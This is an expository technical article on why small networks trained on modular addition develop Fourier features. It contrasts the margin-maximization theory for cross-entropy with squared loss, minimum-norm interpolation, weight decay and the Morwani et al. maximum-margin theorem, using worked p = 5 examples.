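# Cross-Entropy Margin Bias and Squared Loss in Networks That Learn Group Arithmetic

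## Modular addition, Fourier features and the two loss functions

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, for example, 11 + 3 = 2. Researchers use it as a test problem because the whole table of answers is small and its mathematics is fully worked out, so they can compare a trained network's weights with an exact theory. Small networks trained on the problem end up with weights in the shape of cosine waves, known as Fourier features. In effect, they add two numbers by converting each to an angle and adding the angles. They learn to do this even though each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

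One explanation for the waves starts from the loss function, the formula that measures a network's errors and that training gradually reduces. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, training tends towards networks whose right answers beat the wrong ones by the widest margin, and for modular addition these networks consist of waves. But networks trained with squared loss also develop waves, even though the margin theorems do not cover that loss.

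### The task and the network

The task is to find a + b mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p, for two integers a and b between 0 and p−1. Here p is an odd prime. The network receives each integer as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the integer's position and 0 elsewhere. The network returns p raw scores, called logits, one for each possible answer c, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

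The addition table has only p² entries, one for each possible pair. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on part of such tables and tested them on the rest. Much of the theory instead assumes training on the complete table. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also train mainly on the complete table, because training is steadier there and the weights are easier to read. The waves still appear when no entries are missing, as Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where Do Features Come From?*, so they are not merely a by-product of guessing missing entries.

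The simplest network that shows the effect cleanly has two layers and no biases (constant terms). Each neuron has three weight vectors of length p: u for the first input, v for the second, and w for the output. Given the pair (a, b), the neuron looks up the entries u_a and v_b, adds them, squares the sum and multiplies the result by w. The whole network adds up its neurons:

f(a, b) = Σ (u_a + v_b)² w, summed over neurons.

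This is the quadratic network. The square is essential because it expands to u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b², whose middle term is the only one that depends on the two inputs jointly. Many experiments use other architectures, such as transformers or networks with ReLU neurons (which replace negative values by zero), but the square keeps the algebra exact.

### Frequencies, worked by hand for p = 5

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of waves, where the wave of frequency k completes k full cycles over the list. For a weight vector u, the coefficient

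û(k) = Σ_a u_a exp(−2πi ka/p)

records how strongly frequency k is present and where its wave starts (its phase). Frequency 0 is the constant part. For real-valued weights, frequencies k and p−k carry the same information, which leaves (p−1)/2 distinct nonzero frequencies: two when p = 5, and 56 when p = 113. A neuron is a Fourier feature if its u, v and w are all cosines of one shared frequency. He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23 and found that every neuron had settled on a single frequency, and that between them the neurons covered all 11.

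Modular addition can be done with waves by giving each answer c the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). For example, if p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the right answer is 7 mod 5 = 2.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score from k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of 5, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. At any other answer, the angle is not a whole number of turns and the score is lower. One frequency is therefore enough to get every sum right. The right answer's lead over the nearest wrong answer is 0.69 for p = 5, but it shrinks quickly as p grows, to about 0.0015 for p = 113. Adding frequencies helps because their peaks coincide only at the right answer. With both frequencies, the lead for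 p = 5 rises to 2.5, and all the wrong answers have the same score.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found this scheme in a small transformer trained with p = 113. The transformer relied on five of the 56 frequencies, and cosines of the form above explained 95% of the variation in its logits.

The quadratic network can produce these scores exactly, though no single neuron can. Two neurons make a product, since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. With α, β and γ for the angles of a, b and c, school trigonometry gives

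cos(α+β−γ) = cos α cos β cos γ − sin α sin β cos γ + sin α cos β sin γ + cos α sin β sin γ.

Each of the four terms is the product of a function of a, a function of b and an output wave in c, so each needs two neurons. Eight neurons therefore compute one frequency, and 16 compute both frequencies for p = 5. Every neuron is a Fourier feature, because a sine is a cosine with a shifted phase.

The frequencies also have a more general description, which matters for tasks beyond addition. A group is a set with an operation that can always be undone, such as the numbers 0 to p−1 under modular addition, or the ways of shuffling five cards. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices mirrors the group's operation. It is irreducible, or an irrep for short, if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. For modular addition, the natural choice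 is to represent a by a rotation of the plane through the angle 2πka/p, because applying the rotations for a and b in turn gives the rotation for a + b. Each nonzero frequency k gives one such irrep, and frequency 0 gives the trivial one, in which every element becomes the number 1. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, noticed that the cosine score is, up to a factor of 2, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for a times the matrix for b times the inverse of the matrix for c. This trace can be computed for a representation of any finite group, and it is always largest at the right answer.

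### Cross-entropy and squared loss

Write z_c for the logit of answer c, and y for the right answer. Cross-entropy converts the logits to probabilities, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total (the softmax), and takes minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability:

cross-entropy = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_c exp(z_c) ) = log( 1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_c)) ).

Squared loss compares the logits with the one-hot code of the right answer, entry by entry:

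squared loss = (z_y − 1)² + Σ_{c≠y} z_c².

Both training losses are sums or averages over all training pairs. The margin on one pair is the right answer's logit minus the largest wrong logit, and the margin on a dataset is the smallest margin on any of its pairs. The table below gives both losses for p = 5 when all four wrong answers share the same logit. Every row except the one marked "plus 0.2" is a multiple of the two-frequency scores worked out above.

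| Right logit, each wrong logit | Margin | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1.609 | 1 |
| 0.8, −0.2 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0 (the row above plus 0.2) | 1 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 2, −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.284 | 2 |
| 4, −1 | 5 | 0.027 | 13 |
| 8, −2 | 10 | 0.0002 | 65 |

Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so adding 0.2 to all of them does not change it. Once every training pair is classified correctly, multiplying the logits by a factor above 1 always lowers the loss, but never to zero. Squared loss is zero when the correct logit is 1 and the others are 0. It penalizes overshooting these targets just as it does undershooting them, which is why the last row has by far the best margin but the worst squared loss.

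The 0.2 in the second row is left over because the constant is missing. The nonzero frequencies can produce only scores that sum to zero, while the entries of the one-hot code sum to 1. Subtracting 1/p from every entry gives the centered target, here 0.8 and −0.2, which the two frequencies match exactly. The same calculation works for any p. In *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026), the complete addition table is a sum of p complex waves of equal size, and each wave that a network of multiplying units learns under squared loss removes 1/p of the starting loss. The constant is one of those p waves, so omitting it leaves 1/p of the starting loss, which is 0.2 here.

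At large margins, the cross-entropy loss on a pair is close to a sum of terms exp(−gap), one for each wrong answer, because log(1 + x) is close to x when x is small. The loss therefore has an exponential tail, in which each extra unit of margin divides it by about e. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) makes the relation exact by defining the margin m as the correct logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the wrong logits. The loss is then log(1 + exp(−m)). This m is smaller than the gap to the largest wrong logit by at most log(p−1).

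Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, stress that squared loss has minimizers at finite weights, whereas cross-entropy has none on data that the model can classify perfectly, so the weights must grow without limit to drive the loss to zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, observed this growth in networks trained on modular addition. Once the networks classified every training pair correctly, their updates mostly aligned with the direction that scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction.

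Squared loss is a workable choice for training a network to pick one answer out of p. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared it with cross-entropy on standard language, speech and vision benchmarks. They found squared loss as good or better on most of the language and speech tasks, and cross-entropy slightly better in vision. For theory, the practical difference is that squared loss permits interpolation, an exact fit to every target, while cross-entropy, according to *Fit without fear* (2021), leads away from interpolating solutions.

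### Scale, weight decay and grokking

Multiplying every weight in the quadratic network by s multiplies the squared sum by s² and the output weight by s, so the logits and the raw margin grow by a factor of s³. Doubling the weights therefore multiplies the margin by eight without changing any prediction. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, call a network homogeneous of order L when scaling the weights by s scales the output by s to the power L, so the quadratic network has order 3. To compare networks fairly, one rescales the weights to norm one before measuring the margin. The result is the normalized margin, which for the quadratic network equals the raw margin divided by the cube of the weight norm.

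The result depends on the norm used. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses the L2,3 norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed Euclidean norms. The exponent 3 matches the order of the network.

Weight decay is the usual way to limit the growth of the weights. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared Euclidean norm of the weights to the loss. With cross-entropy, weight decay determines where the growth stops. Barron and colleagues, using a version of the loss that avoids a common rounding error, trained networks on addition modulo 31 and saw margins level off with weight decay and keep rising without it. The level also depended on a small constant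 in their optimizer, so it was not a property of the loss alone. With squared loss, the logits already have a finite target, and a weight penalty instead helps to choose among the many networks that fit the data. The one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolant.

The literature often discusses weight decay because of grokking, in which a network generalizes to held-out pairs long after it has fitted its training pairs. In the first report, Power and colleagues trained a transformer on half the table for division modulo 97. It fitted the training half in under a thousand steps but needed close to a million to get the other half right. They found weight decay especially effective at reducing the data a network needs. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, but Prieto and colleagues traced many such failures to rounding errors in the softmax and obtained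 grokking without weight decay after removing those errors. When a network trains on the complete table, no pairs remain to generalize to, so explaining why generalization comes late does not by itself explain why the weights are waves.

### The puzzle

With these terms the difficulty can be put as four statements, each of which has good support.

1. Margin maximization explains the Fourier features. Morwani and colleagues proved that, on the complete table, quadratic networks with the largest normalized L2,3 margin consist of them.
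2. Margin maximization needs a loss with an exponential tail. The proofs by Soudry and colleagues for linear models, and by Lyu and Li for homogeneous networks, both assume one.
3. Squared loss has no such tail. It rises again once the right logit passes 1.
4. Squared loss yields the features anyway. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained periodic weights with squared loss and plain gradient descent, without any regularization.

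Finding Fourier features under squared loss does not contradict the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, which describes what maximum-margin networks look like, however they were trained. But it weakens the claim that margin bias causes the features, because they would need another cause under squared loss, and that cause might also operate under cross-entropy. Two years after the margin theorem, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), which studies the same quadratic network, listed a precise theoretical explanation of the features as an open problem.

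There are three possible explanations for why the two losses produce similar networks. Each loss may have its own mechanism, margin maximization for cross-entropy and something like norm minimization for squared loss, in which case the resemblance still needs explaining. A single mechanism may instead drive both, and the best place to look for it is probably early in training, while the logits are still near zero and neither the exponential tail of cross-entropy nor the finite target of squared loss has had much effect. Or the two losses may have different biases that select the same network on this task, because the addition table is so symmetric that the widest-margin network is also the smallest-norm exact fit. In that case, the agreement should fail when the table is incomplete, when the norm changes, or when a less regular group replaces addition.

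## Why maximum-margin theorems need a loss with an exponential tail

Two kinds of theorem connect cross-entropy with the widest margin. Implicit-bias theorems describe where gradient descent leads without a weight penalty. Regularization theorems describe the minimum of a loss that includes a small weight penalty, regardless of how that minimum is found. The margin theorem for modular addition relies on a regularization theorem, so it does not automatically apply to training without a penalty.

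### How the smallest margins take over

A linear model scores an input x as w·x. With labels +1 and −1, the margin on an example is its label times its score. For two examples, (1, 0) and (3, 1), both with label +1, the weights (w₁, w₂) give margins of w₁ and 3w₁ + w₂. Among weights of norm one, the weights (1, 0) make the smaller of these margins as large as possible, because w₁ cannot exceed 1 and the second margin is then 3.

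In gradient descent, each of these examples pushes the weights along its own input with a force equal to the downward slope of the loss at its margin. The table gives the forces from the first and second examples under three losses as the weights grow in the direction (1, 0).

| Weights | Margins | Exponential loss | Loss 1/margin | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 3 | 0.37, 0.050 | 1, 0.11 | 0, −4 |
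| (3, 0) | 3, 9 | 0.050, 0.00012 | 0.11, 0.012 | −4, −16 |
| (5, 0) | 5, 15 | 0.0067, 0.0000003 | 0.04, 0.0044 | −8, −28 |

The exponential loss is exp(−margin), and cross-entropy approaches it at large margins. Under the exponential loss, the second example's force is 14% of the first's in the top row and less than 0.01% in the bottom row. Both forces shrink, but the force from the example with the larger margin shrinks much faster. In the end, only the example with the smaller margin affects the direction of the weights, and it pushes them along (1, 0).

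Soudry and colleagues turn this observation into a proof for any number of examples. As the weights grow, the gradient comes to consist almost entirely of contributions from the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors. The weights then point along a sum of support vectors with no negative coefficients. This is the optimality condition for the following problem:

minimize ‖w‖² subject to every margin being at least 1.

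Finding the smallest weights that reach a margin of 1 is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin, because those weights have the largest margin for their size.

The theorem assumes data that a linear model can classify perfectly, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail, and a small enough fixed step size. From any starting point, the weights after t steps equal ŵ log t plus a remainder, where ŵ solves the problem above and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. Cross-entropy with several classes behaves the same way, with one constraint for each wrong class.

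The two-point example shows where the logarithm comes from. The weight w₁ grows at a rate of about exp(−w₁), so it grows like log t, while w₂ grows at a rate proportional to 1/t³ and soon almost stops. The direction approaches (1, 0) only because w₁ keeps growing while w₂ stays nearly constant, so the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t. Going from a million steps to a trillion only halves that error. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, but its validation error fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

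### From linear models to networks

Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, including those with quadratic neurons. They study gradient descent with small steps and gradient flow, its limit as the step size goes to zero. Their theorem applies once the loss summed over all examples falls below a threshold that guarantees every example is classified correctly. For cross-entropy, this threshold is log 2, or 0.693. The complete addition table for p = 113 has 12,769 pairs, so the mean loss must be below about 0.00005.

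From that moment on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls. For the exponential loss it is

log(1 / total loss) / ‖θ‖^L,

where θ stands for all the weights and L is the order of the network. The numerator differs from the smallest margin by at most log N for N examples, a gap that stops mattering as the weights grow. To show that the ratio cannot fall, Lyu and Li split the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Lengthening cannot lower the smoothed margin, and turning raises it. For a network of order 3, the norm grows only as the cube root of log t, so the raw margin grows like log t, as in the linear case.

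Lyu and Li also show that every limit point of the weights' direction is the direction of a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point of the same problem as before, which is to minimize the squared Euclidean norm of the weights subject to every margin being at least 1. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. In a linear model every such point is the optimum, but in a network it may not be.

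A toy network with two weights, a and b, illustrates the gap. Its margin on a single training example is a³ + 2b³, which has order 3, like that of the quadratic network. Among weights of norm one, (0, 1) gives the best margin, 2, while (1, 0) gives only 1 but is also a KKT point. If both weights start positive and a starts more than twice as large as b, gradient flow converges in direction to (1, 0), because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own square and the ratio of a to b grows without bound. The normalized margin then approaches 1, half the best possible value.

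Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of the weights converges, and they describe a smooth homogeneous function on which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for homogeneous networks built from standard components such as linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. They proved that the normalized weights converge because their path has finite length. If the gradients also vary smoothly enough, the negative gradient of the loss aligns with the weights. The proof covers gradient flow on two-class problems, though Ji and Telgarsky expect their methods to extend to cross-entropy with more classes.

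Stronger results show that training reaches the global maximum margin, or nearly so, in two special cases. One is a deep linear network. The other is a two-layer network with squared ReLU neurons and fixed output signs, provided that every possible direction already has a neuron close to it and each neuron is already close to its own final direction. Neither case includes the quadratic network, which has order 3 and also trains its output weights. For modular addition, these implicit-bias theorems therefore lead only to a candidate for the maximum margin, measured in the Euclidean norm rather than the L2,3 norm.

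### A vanishing penalty and a free choice of norm

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, avoid both limitations by adding an explicit penalty. They consider the global minimum of

loss + λ‖θ‖^r

for a homogeneous network that can classify the training data perfectly. The norm can be any norm and r any positive power. As λ shrinks to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimizer tends to the largest value that any setting of the weights can achieve. Morwani and colleagues rely on this theorem, with cross-entropy over many classes and the L2,3 norm.

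A short comparison shows why it holds. Let R be the norm of the minimizer, which grows without limit as λ shrinks because cross-entropy always rewards larger logits. Now take a maximum-margin network and scale it to the same norm R. The two networks pay the same penalty, so the minimizer's loss cannot be the higher of the two. If the maximum-margin network has raw margin M, its total loss over N examples and p classes is at most N(p−1) exp(−M). If the minimizer has raw margin m, its worst example alone costs at least half of exp(−m). Putting the two together gives

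m ≥ M − log(2N(p−1)).

The minimizer's raw margin thus falls short of the maximum margin M by at most a fixed amount, while M grows with R. For the complete table with p = 113, this amount is about 15, so the minimizer is within 10% of the maximum when M is 150, but the inequality guarantees nothing useful when M is 15. The argument therefore constrains the features only if weight decay is weak enough to let the logits grow large.

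The theorem also leaves open whether training finds the global minimum. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent does so for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but only with neurons of order 2. They also trained a ReLU network on 200 synthetic examples from a large random start, with and without a weight penalty. The network fitted the data within 50 steps. After 20,000 steps, the penalized version had the larger normalized margin and better test accuracy, which suggests that without a penalty the implicit bias can take a very long time to have an effect.

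### Which tails are steep enough

The comparison above used one property of the loss: at large scale, a slightly smaller margin on one example costs more than all the examples together would cost at the larger margin. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, made this property into a general condition for linear models. For a loss ℓ that never increases with the margin, they ask that the ratio

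ℓ((1−ε)t) / ℓ(t)

grow without limit, for every ε > 0, as t approaches infinity or some finite value. If it does, the penalized solutions tend to the maximum margin as the penalty vanishes.

The exponential loss meets the condition, since the ratio is exp(εt). So does the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. For the loss 1/t, the ratio is 1/(1−ε) at every scale. A margin 10% too small raises the loss on that example by only 11%, no matter how large the weights are, and lower losses on many other examples can easily outweigh that increase.

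The hinge loss of support vector machines, which is zero for every margin above 1, also meets the condition, because the ratio becomes infinite as t approaches 1. Squared loss would meet it too if it were zero for margins above the target, so it fails because it rises beyond the target, not because it is a square. The maximum-margin result for hinge loss does need the penalty, however. Without it, gradient descent stops as soon as every margin reaches 1, and may not reach the widest margin.

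Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, studied linear models trained without a penalty on convex losses that decrease strictly to zero, including those with non-exponential tails. They showed that if either gradient descent or the sequence of norm-limited solutions converges to a direction, the other converges to the same direction, so implicit bias and vanishing regularization agree. This can fail in the toy network with margin a³ + 2b³, where a global minimizer always converges to b but gradient flow may converge to a.

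The shared direction is always the maximum-margin direction when the loss has an exponential tail, but with a polynomial tail the limit still exists and can be a different direction. In the table above, the loss 1/margin gives the second example 11% of the first one's force in every row, so the second example's influence never fades. For those two examples, the direction settles at about (1, 0.08) instead of (1, 0). With 100 copies of the second example, it settles at about (1, 0.32), although copies do not change the maximum margin.

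The margin can fall much further below the maximum. For a loss that falls as the power −b of the margin, Ji and colleagues construct datasets of n examples on which the maximum margin stays constant but the limiting direction has a margin of order n^(−1/(b+1)). The exponent arises because a single example at a small margin m contributes a gradient of about m^(−(b+1)), which has to balance the gradients from about n examples at ordinary margins. With b = 1 and a million examples, the margin is on the order of a thousandth. Ji and colleagues also construct a decreasing loss that alternates between exp(−z) and 1/z, under which the direction never converges.

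The tail need not be exactly exponential, as long as the relative influence of the larger margins goes to zero. The condition of Rosset and colleagues also allows tails such as exp(−√t), which fall more slowly than exp(−t) but faster than any inverse power of t.

### What selects the solution under squared loss

With targets of +1, the squared loss on the two examples is (w₁ − 1)² + (3w₁ + w₂ − 1)². At the maximum-margin weights (1, 0), the first example is on target and contributes no gradient. The second has a score of 3, so training lowers that score to 1. Training converges to (1, −2), the only weights that fit both targets. These weights classify both examples correctly, but their normalized margin is 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 1 for (1, 0).

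When a linear model has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights can fit the data exactly, and the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input, so gradient descent can change the weights only by linear combinations of the inputs. With squared loss, it converges to the exact fit nearest its starting point, which is the minimum-norm interpolant if the weights start at zero.

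If we add a third coordinate that is zero in both inputs, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so a weight that starts at 5 stays at 5 under either loss. Training with squared loss ends at the weights (1, −2, 5). Under cross-entropy, however, the first weight grows without limit, so the 5 becomes negligible by comparison and the direction of the weights still tends to (1, 0, 0).

Vanishing weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point, and the proof applies to networks as well as linear models. Let θ* be the smallest-norm weights that fit every target exactly. With penalty λ‖θ‖², the objective at θ* is λ‖θ*‖², because the loss there is zero. The objective at the global minimizer can be no higher, so its norm is no larger than that of θ* and its loss is at most λ‖θ*‖², which vanishes with λ. In the limit, the weights fit every target exactly and have the smallest possible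 norm. The argument works for any norm and requires only that the network can fit the targets and that its outputs vary continuously with its weights. It doesn't require homogeneity or a loss with an exponential tail. Like the theorem of Wei and colleagues, it applies to global minimizers and doesn't establish whether training finds them.

There is less theory for networks trained with squared loss and no penalty. Soudry and colleagues discuss earlier evidence that, when a matrix is learned as a product of two smaller factors, gradient descent leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of singular values. This evidence applies only when the initial weights and the steps are both vanishingly small. At the other extreme, very wide networks with suitable random initial weights behave like linear models on fixed features, and gradient descent finds a fit close to its starting point. Because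 the hidden weights hardly move, that regime cannot explain how random weights turn into waves.

### When the two solutions coincide

For targets of +1 and −1, the two selection rules differ by a single symbol:

- maximum margin: minimize ‖w‖² subject to every margin ≥ 1;
- minimum-norm interpolation: minimize ‖w‖² subject to every margin = 1.

The maximum-margin solution and the minimum-norm interpolant are the same exactly when every example is a support vector. An exact fit always satisfies the maximum-margin constraints, so the maximum-margin solution, scaled to a margin of 1, never has a larger norm than the interpolant. If every example then has a margin of 1, the maximum-margin solution is also an exact fit, and no exact fit has a smaller norm. If some margin exceeds 1, it does not fit the targets, so the two solutions differ.

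In linear models there is a simple test. Write the interpolant as a combination of the examples, each multiplied by its label, and look at the signs of the coefficients. Support vectors can only push the weights towards larger margins, so the interpolant is the maximum-margin solution if and only if no coefficient is negative. For the first pair of examples,

(1, −2) = 7 × (1, 0) − 2 × (3, 1).

The −2 is the backward push that brings the second score down from 3 to 1, which the maximum-margin problem does not allow. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 1), again with targets of +1,

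(1/3, 1/3) = 1/9 × (1, 2) + 1/9 × (2, 1).

Both coefficients are positive, and (1/3, 1/3) is the solution to both problems.

High dimension can make every example a support vector. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) proved this for random Gaussian inputs with enough dimensions, and showed that the maximum-margin and minimum-norm least-squares solutions are then identical. Random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so fitting one example barely changes the predictions on the others, and no example needs a coefficient whose sign opposes its label. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) extended the result to broader conditions and proved a nearly matching converse.

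This reasoning does not apply to the one-hot inputs of the addition table, because each pair (a, b) shares a number in the same position with 2(p−1) other pairs. The second two-point example suggests symmetry as another reason. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges (1, 2) and (2, 1) and leaves the problem unchanged. The maximum-margin solution of a linear problem is unique, so the swap must leave that solution unchanged too, and its two weights must be equal. Both examples therefore have the same margin, and both are support vectors.

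Part of the argument carries over to networks with many classes. Suppose that a maximum-margin network, scaled to a margin of 1, has logits that sum to zero and puts every wrong answer exactly 1 below the right one on every input pair. It then fits the centered target exactly, with the smallest norm of any exact fit. This does not establish whether the quadratic network meets these conditions on the addition table, because its optimum is not unique and the swapping argument does not settle the question.

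### Fixed weight decay and other optimizers

In practice, weight decay usually stays at a fixed positive strength, which neither kind of theorem covers exactly. The implicit-bias theorems assume no decay, while the theorem of Wei and colleagues describes the limit as decay goes to zero. Soudry and colleagues note that at any fixed positive strength, the minimizer is generally not a maximum-margin solution, even in a linear model.

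The optimizer also affects which solution training approaches. In a two-dimensional example, Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, for two million epochs. It classified every example correctly but, unlike gradient descent, did not approach the Euclidean maximum margin. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends toward the widest margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The theorems of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky therefore do not cover a network trained with Adam, even if it is homogeneous.

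Homogeneity may matter less. Biases and skip connections (links that bypass a layer) break it, but Lyu and Li saw the normalized margin keep rising in a convolutional network with biases. Ji and Telgarsky saw margins settle in DenseNet, an image network with both biases and skip connections.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, give the clearest case of modular addition outside these conditions. They train ReLU networks with weight decay and updates whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. To track the features, they measure the share of variation in the hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b. In 20 runs with p = 31, they followed a stretch of 7,500 updates during which the networks classified every training pair correctly and the cross-entropy varied by less than 8%. Over that stretch, the share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12,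 and accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%.

They also prove that features can change in this way while the loss is very high. A wide enough network, trained from specially constructed weights on nearly half the table, keeps its cross-entropy within about 0.02 of log p, the loss from guessing uniformly, while the share grows by almost 0.1 and held-out accuracy goes from zero to one. When every training pair is correct and the loss is that close to log p, the softmax gives nearly equal probability to all p answers on most pairs. The pairs with the smallest margins then do not dominate the gradient, so the exponential tail cannot account for the change in the features.

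## What margin maximization proves about modular addition

Morwani and colleagues' theorem gives the exact maximum normalized L2,3 margin on the complete addition table and the form of every neuron in any quadratic network that reaches it.

### The theorem

Take an odd prime p and a quadratic network with at least 4(p−1) neurons. When its L2,3 norm is one, its largest possible margin on the complete table is

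γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p−1)).

In any network that reaches this margin, every nonzero neuron has the form

u_a = λ cos(θ_u + 2πka/p), v_b = λ cos(θ_v + 2πkb/p), w_c = λ cos(θ_w + 2πkc/p).

Within each neuron, the three vectors share one amplitude λ and one nonzero frequency k, and the output phase is the sum of the input phases, θ_w = θ_u + θ_v. Amplitudes, frequencies and phases can differ between neurons, but each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies must occur in at least one neuron.

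The margin γ* is small because it is measured on a network with an L2,3 norm of one. γ* is 0.0304 for p = 5 and 0.00046 for p = 71. Since the raw margin grows with the cube of the norm, a network for p = 71 needs a norm of about 28 to reach a raw margin of 10.

The width 4(p−1) allows eight neurons for each frequency, as in the trigonometric construction described earlier. For p = 5, that construction has a margin of 2.5 and cubed neuron norms that sum to 82.2. Their ratio is 0.0304, so the construction reaches the maximum.

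Quadratic networks can also solve the task without waves. Morwani and colleagues construct one that memorizes the table, using two neurons for each of the p² entries. Each weight vector has a single nonzero entry, so its power is equal at every frequency. The network gets every sum right, but for p = 71 it uses 10,082 neurons instead of 280. Even with the best scaling of its weights, its normalized margin is about a sixth of γ*.

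### From the whole table to one neuron

The dataset margin is hard to maximize directly because it depends on the worst pair, and a change in the weights can make a different pair the worst. The proof therefore works with the average margin over all pairs. Suppose some network θ* has the largest average margin of any network of norm one, and has the same margin on every pair. Then for any other network θ of norm one,

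smallest margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ ≤ average margin of θ* = smallest margin of θ*.

So θ* also has the largest dataset margin. Morwani and colleagues call θ*, together with the weights the average gives the pairs, a certificate pair. Other datasets may need unequal weights. Equal weights work here because the table is symmetric. Adding s to every a, t to every b and s + t to every answer leaves the table unchanged, and some shift of this kind takes any pair to any other.

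The average margin still does not split into separate contributions from the neurons, because it subtracts the largest wrong logit, and which wrong logit is largest depends on all the neurons together. The proof replaces the largest wrong logit with the average of the p−1 wrong logits. The resulting class-weighted margin is never smaller than the true margin and equals it only when all the wrong logits are the same.

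In the earlier example with p = 5, frequency 1 alone has a true margin of 0.69 but a class-weighted margin of 1.25. With both frequencies, all wrong answers have the same score, and both margins are 2.5.

The class-weighted margin is a sum of contributions from the neurons, and each neuron's contribution scales with the cube of its norm. If the best neuron of Euclidean norm one contributes γ on average, a neuron of norm r contributes at most γr³. When the network's L2,3 norm is one, the r³ terms sum to 1, so the total contribution is at most γ. The network reaches γ only if every nonzero neuron is a scaled copy of a best unit-norm neuron, but it can divide its norm among such neurons in any proportions.

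The proof uses the L2,3 norm because of this freedom. If the Euclidean norm of the whole network were fixed instead, the sum of the r³ would be largest with all the weight in one neuron, and 16 equal neurons would reach only a quarter of that value. But a single quadratic neuron gives the same answer for every pair, because it multiplies w by a number that is never negative, so the proof does not work for the Euclidean norm. Edelman and colleagues describe L2,3 as the natural norm for quadratic neurons, just as the Euclidean norm is for ReLU neurons, which have order 2.

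### Why each neuron has a single frequency

It remains to find the best single neuron. Its logit is (u_a + v_b)² w_{a+b} for the right answer and the same expression with the index of w shifted by some δ for a wrong answer. Expanding the square gives three terms. In the term u_a² w_{a+b−δ}, if a stays fixed while b runs through all its values, the index of w takes every value exactly once. Its average is therefore the same for every δ, and the term cancels when we subtract wrong logits from right ones. The term with v_b² cancels in the same way, leaving only 2u_a v_b w_{a+b−δ}.

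Now write u, v and w as sums of waves. A product of frequency j from u, frequency k from v and frequency l from w has frequency j + l in a and frequency k + l in b. Averaged over all pairs, it vanishes unless both of these are zero, so the three frequencies must match. The neuron's average class-weighted margin is then

2/((p−1)p²) × Σ_{k≠0} û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k).

The sum is the alignment functional, which measures how well a neuron's three weight vectors match the addition rule. In the factor before it, the 2 comes from expanding the square and the 1/p³ from converting the three vectors from waves. The p/(p−1) appears because the average over wrong answers leaves out the right one. Frequency 0 drops out because it adds the same amount to right and wrong logits.

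The terms for k and −k combine into

2 |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(θ_u + θ_v − θ_w),

where the phases are those of frequency k. Changing a phase does not change the neuron's norm. The best neuron therefore makes the cosine equal to 1, which gives θ_w = θ_u + θ_v.

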